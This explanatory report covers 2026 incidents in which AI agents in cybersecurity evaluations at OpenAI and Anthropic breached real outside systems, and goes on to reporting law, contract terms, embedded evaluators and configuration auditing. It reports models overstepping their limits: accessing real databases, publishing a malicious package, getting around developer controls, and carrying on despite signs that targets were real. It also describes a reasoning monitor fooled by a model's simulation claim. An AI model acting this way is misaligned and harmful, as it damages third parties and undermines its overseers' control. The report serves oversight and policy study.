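After the incident, OpenAI tested how much the configuration had contributed. Using the scaffold and system prompt from its products could reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The original technical report calls these experiments preliminary, so the exact factor is uncertain, but the results suggest that the same weights posed a much greater risk in OpenAI's test environment than they would have in its products.

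### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in environments run by Irregular, an evaluation company. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

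The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

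Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching for evidence of internet use works better here than searching only the runs that were supposed to have access, because the records of which runs had access were wrong.

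Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After testing how the models responded to altered evidence, it concluded that they had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems might be real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

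The diagnosis affects how much of the fleet needs attention. If open internet access had been the only cause, Anthropic could have blocked it and checked other test environments. Reckless behaviour comes from the model, so it could appear in any deployment that gives the model a similar task and enough access. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

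Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked all three, and the automatic review in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A monitor for this kind of failure should also check evidence from outside the model, such as network records.

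All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain and cites the outlet's earlier reporting on breaches at three AI companies that involved one vendor. An error by a shared test supplier can affect every developer that uses it, just as an error in a shared model can affect all 200 hospitals.

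### What the developers had missed, and what they changed

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Missed configuration facts | A shared service connected separate agents to each other and to the internet; the monitors used elsewhere did not cover these evaluations | A partner's environment had open internet access; prompts set no limits on targets; nobody monitored the runs in real time |
| Time to detection | Nearly eight weeks from the first sighting of unauthorised access to the link with Hugging Face; about nine days from the start of the main intrusion | About three months for the earliest incident in the first search; about seven months for the one in January |
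| Paused | ExploitGym; the research model and its derivatives; reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | All cyber evaluations at first; higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| Restart | One workload at a time, under new controls | Cyber evaluations under new rules; some high-risk training environments still paused on 31 August |

Under both companies' safety frameworks, these were tests and not deployments, so the frameworks did not require anyone to record the facts in the first row. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic for starting its review only after OpenAI's disclosure and says there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic partly agrees, conceding that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that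 for most evaluations it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks partners to confirm that every task is solvable, which addresses the problem that contributed to OpenAI's incident. In April, before the disclosures, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. In some cases its automated monitors had already flagged a flaw, but human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

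OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For Astra-class models, the rule also covers all other tool use. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this account on 26 August.

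The company has also changed the default response to an alert. Staff aim to be notified within 30 minutes when the monitor finds concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders had let the run continue while its significance was unclear. An hour's delay would have been short enough for an intrusion that took days, but it could be too long for an agent with access to a bank's live systems.

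OpenAI's newer framework, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats research as a separate stage, which brings test environments like this one under the policy. The company's incident plan will also specify who can stop an activity and who can approve restarting it. Neither change guarantees that a team noticing something odd in May will tell the people handling an outage in July, so the escalation rules have to cover observations that don't yet look like incidents.

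### Legal duties to report incidents

California and the European Union both require some developers to report serious incidents:

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police |
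| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the voluntary Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | The system's provider, to national authorities | Generally 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

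SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Neither developer has reported injuries from the 2026 incidents, so only the last category could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke that. It is debatable whether the agents used deception against OpenAI and whether the catastrophic risk rose enough to qualify. A developer could read the definition narrowly and conclude that it had nothing to report.

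The EU's Code covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories have five days to report. The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to the hospital because they list emergency triage as a high-risk use. Once those rules apply, the vendor would normally have to report a death caused by the assistant, although medical-device law may govern much of that duty. The hospital would have to tell the vendor first, and the developer of the underlying model might learn of the death only if the vendor passed the report on.

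These deadlines generally start when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. A developer that doesn't notice an intrusion for seven months misses no deadline in that time, so the law gives it little reason to look harder. A safety framework can fill this gap by setting a deadline for investigating the first credible warning and requiring the developer to publish how long each incident went unnoticed.

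## Dividing responsibility and checking that the policy was followed

The organisation that knows about a risk is often not the one that can reduce it, and this is a problem for most of the work described so far. For example, a hospital may learn that a patient died after bad advice from its triage assistant, but it can't inspect or repair the model, while the developer can do both but may never hear about the death.

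Five kinds of organisation are involved: the developer, the cloud platform, the software vendor that builds the product (often called an *integrator*), the deployer, and the regulator. The table shows who is responsible for each of the main tasks for the triage assistant.

| Task | Who has the information | Who has the power | Can one party do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Developer and platform know the keys and filter settings, vendor knows the scaffold, hospital knows the users | Developer or platform can refuse requests from unrecorded deployments | **No** |
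| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developer | Developer | Yes, except for versions that others fine-tune |
| Testing the whole product | Vendor, with the developer's test results | Vendor | **No** |
| Local validation | Hospital | Hospital, if the vendor provides a trial mode | **No** |
| Minimum safeguards | Whoever runs the model | The same party | Yes |
| Added safeguards | Vendor and hospital | Vendor sets permissions, hospital sets working rules | **No** |
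| Monitoring | Each party has part of the record | Each can act on its own part | **No** |
| Incident response | Often the hospital first | Hospital can stop its own use, developer or platform can stop the fleet | **No** |

Each task marked "No" needs one party accountable for the result, even though others do some of the work. The vendor is the natural choice for testing the product. The developer should lead the inventory because only it and the platforms can see unrecorded deployments.

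The regulator does none of these tasks itself. It can demand records and impose penalties, but it usually acts after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called that attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

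A public body can also have the expertise to check a configuration but not the power to do so. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration. The institute's good evidence was therefore about a different configuration from the one OpenAI released.

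### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. In the hospital example, these three parties are the developer, the vendor and the hospital. The Act has no separate category for cloud platforms, so a platform's duties depend on what it does.

The developer must give vendors documentation about the model's abilities and limits. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, test it, write instructions for its use, and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the vendor about risks it notices.

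A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building one. This happens if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that buys an ordinary office chatbot and writes a system prompt telling it to rank emergency patients has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

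The test for becoming the provider of a *model* is different. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training a model with 100 billion parameters took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The vendor would not become the model's provider, even if the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a modification changes safety.

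The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for the duties on high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, which include many medical devices. A high-risk system already on sale by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline.

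For at least another year, the Act requires the developer to assess its model but doesn't require the vendor to assess the triage assistant. Medical-device law may fill part of this gap. The bank's coding agent isn't on the high-risk list, because the entries for finance cover uses such as credit scoring, so the duty to assess it has to come mostly from contracts.

### What a developer can require by contract

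A developer can make access to its model conditional on almost anything lawful. The difficulty is that it may have no contract with the hospital. It has one with the platform, the platform has one with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the hospital, so each contract must pass the developer's conditions on to the next company. Some conditions are also much easier to verify than others:

| Condition | How the developer could verify it |
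|---|---|
| Keep the default filters on | Directly, from the servers that run the model |
| Test a fine-tuned version before using it | Ask for the results and rerun some of the tests |
| Keep access keys safe | Look for abnormal traffic; Anthropic says stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring |
| Name someone to read alerts | Send a test alert |
| Use the assistant only for adults | Partly, from the content of requests, if monitoring covers it |
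| Have a nurse decide every case | Not from traffic; it needs a visit, or the hospital's results with planted errors |
| Report serious incidents within two days | Only when the developer hears of one from someone else |

Conditions near the bottom of the table still show the hospital the assumptions behind the developer's safety argument, and they settle who is at fault if the hospital ignores those conditions. But a developer shouldn't count an unverified promise as a working safeguard.

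Enforcement is also difficult because the developer's main sanction is to cut off access, and cutting off a hospital's triage assistant without warning could hurt patients. The contract should therefore require the hospital to have a fallback and allow immediate suspension only for urgent dangers. Customers also differ in bargaining power. A large bank may refuse to let the developer inspect anything, while a small clinic will probably accept the standard terms without reading them.

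At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the scaling policy. Anthropic doesn't define "major", and the review presumably leaves out thousands of small customers on standard terms. A contract's wording also shows little about what the customer does. The officer also approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic offsets this concentration of power somewhat by letting staff report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

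### Anthropic's external and procedural reviews

Anthropic says it will work toward regular external review of its Risk Reports, but its policy requires external review in only two situations. One is when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if outsiders can't meaningfully judge its conclusions from the public version. The other situation is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board, requests a review.

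A heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model therefore needs no outside review unless the trust asks for one. When a review takes place, the terms are fairly strong. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold because of the law or its legal rights. They judge the evidence, reasoning and redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

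Anthropic has already gone beyond this minimum, and the reviewers have been willing to disagree with it. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and question wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report's claims extend only as far as Claude Opus 4.6, not to the more capable Mythos Preview. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one.

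These reviews test whether an argument is sound, but a reviewer who reads only the report can't tell whether it has left out a deployment. The February report, for example, left out the human feedback platforms.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it can check whether a report came out on time but not whether the report was right. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that tests in one field were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. It judged the risk minimal but concluded that it needed a better process to track compliance.

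### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to put independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". By late November the two companies had arranged quite different things:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
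| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The biological and chemical chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; talks mainly to pre-approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of monitoring still needs agreement | Results still to come |
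| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI also has an arrangement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what was promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But they can't see customer data, so they are much better placed to check the agents inside Anthropic than the hospital's or the bank's.

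OpenAI's programme disappointed many safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

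Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but raises the more basic objection in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them, so good results on all four would not show whether OpenAI applies its framework to each deployment. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying safety commitments as something embedded evaluators can do, although Anthropic was still working out the details with Accenture, a consulting firm.

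All of these arrangements are voluntary, including the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 instead puts audit requirements in legislation. A developer can't shorten or cancel an audit that the law requires, and its rivals face the same cost. But a required audit can still be shallow. If the law requires auditors to check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a narrow framework can pass easily. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out a similar weakness in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means.

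### Auditing a sample of configurations

An auditor who wants to know whether a framework works across a fleet of 10,000 deployments could proceed like this:

1. Build a list of deployments from server traffic and billing records, without using the developer's inventory.
2. Pick 60 deployments at random, then add those with weakened safeguards and those that could do the most damage.
3. Compare each inventory record with the running system. Are the model, tools and filters the ones on record?
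4. Send each deployment a harmless test request that its filters ought to block.
5. Follow one recent change and one alert from beginning to end, noting who decided what and when.

Financial auditors check in both directions for the same reason. They compare the records with what actually exists to find false entries, and compare what exists with the records to find missing ones. Only the second check would have caught the problem with the feedback platforms, because the record was missing.

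If all 60 records in the random part of the sample are correct, probably fewer than 5% of the rest are wrong. But random sampling is a bad way to find a single dangerous exception, since 60 picks from 10,000 records have only a 0.6% chance of including it. So the auditor also needs to start from the settings that can turn a safeguard off.

Testing a control reveals more than reading its description. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor could test a few customer deployments the same way, if the contracts require customers to cooperate.

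### Signs that a policy exists only on paper

Some evidence would suggest that a developer writes assessments without using them:

- Assessments have later dates than the launches they were meant to inform.
- No assessment has ever delayed, changed or stopped a deployment.
- Exemptions have no end date, or someone renews them all on the same afternoon.
- Staff on call can't name the person who may stop a deployment.
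- Outsiders find most of the serious lapses.
- The company changes a rule shortly before the rule would cost it something.

None of these is proof, because a young policy may not have stopped anything yet and rules sometimes need revising. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the main version history didn't flag the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. An auditor could settle much of a dispute like this by finding out when staff first proposed the change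 and what reasons they gave at the time.

Reported failures are often a good sign. A company that notices it missed a deadline by three days is evidently keeping track. If a company has thousands of deployments and its log contains no lapses, the more likely explanation is that nobody is checking for them.

### Confidentiality and cost

Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors or publish them. The worry is reasonable, since evaluators may work for several developers. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries reporting by Reuters, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent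 chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic is guarding against leaks by binding METR's team with confidentiality agreements and separating it even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Secrecy still makes assessments harder to verify. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

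Confidentiality is a weaker objection to auditing configurations, because whether a filter ran, who approved an exemption and when it expires reveal almost nothing about how to train a better model. Protecting customers' secrets is harder, but an auditor can test the triage assistant with invented patients, and cryptography may help where real data is necessary. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute.

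If each deployment takes an auditor two days, checking all 10,000 would take about 90 person-years, but checking 100 would take less than one. Giving auditors too little time can also make their work less reliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

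Someone also has to pay for evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build it up. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that chooses the auditor, so no auditor depends on pleasing one client.

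The last objection is that checkable rules can make safety work worse. The lead drafter of Anthropic's current policy writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. For example, Anthropic had found that a three-month deadline pushed its teams to run evaluations often when they could have been improving them. Auditors can avoid some of this by counting fewer documents and testing more controls. They can send a test request to see whether a filter blocks it, and a team can't change that result by rushing out a report.
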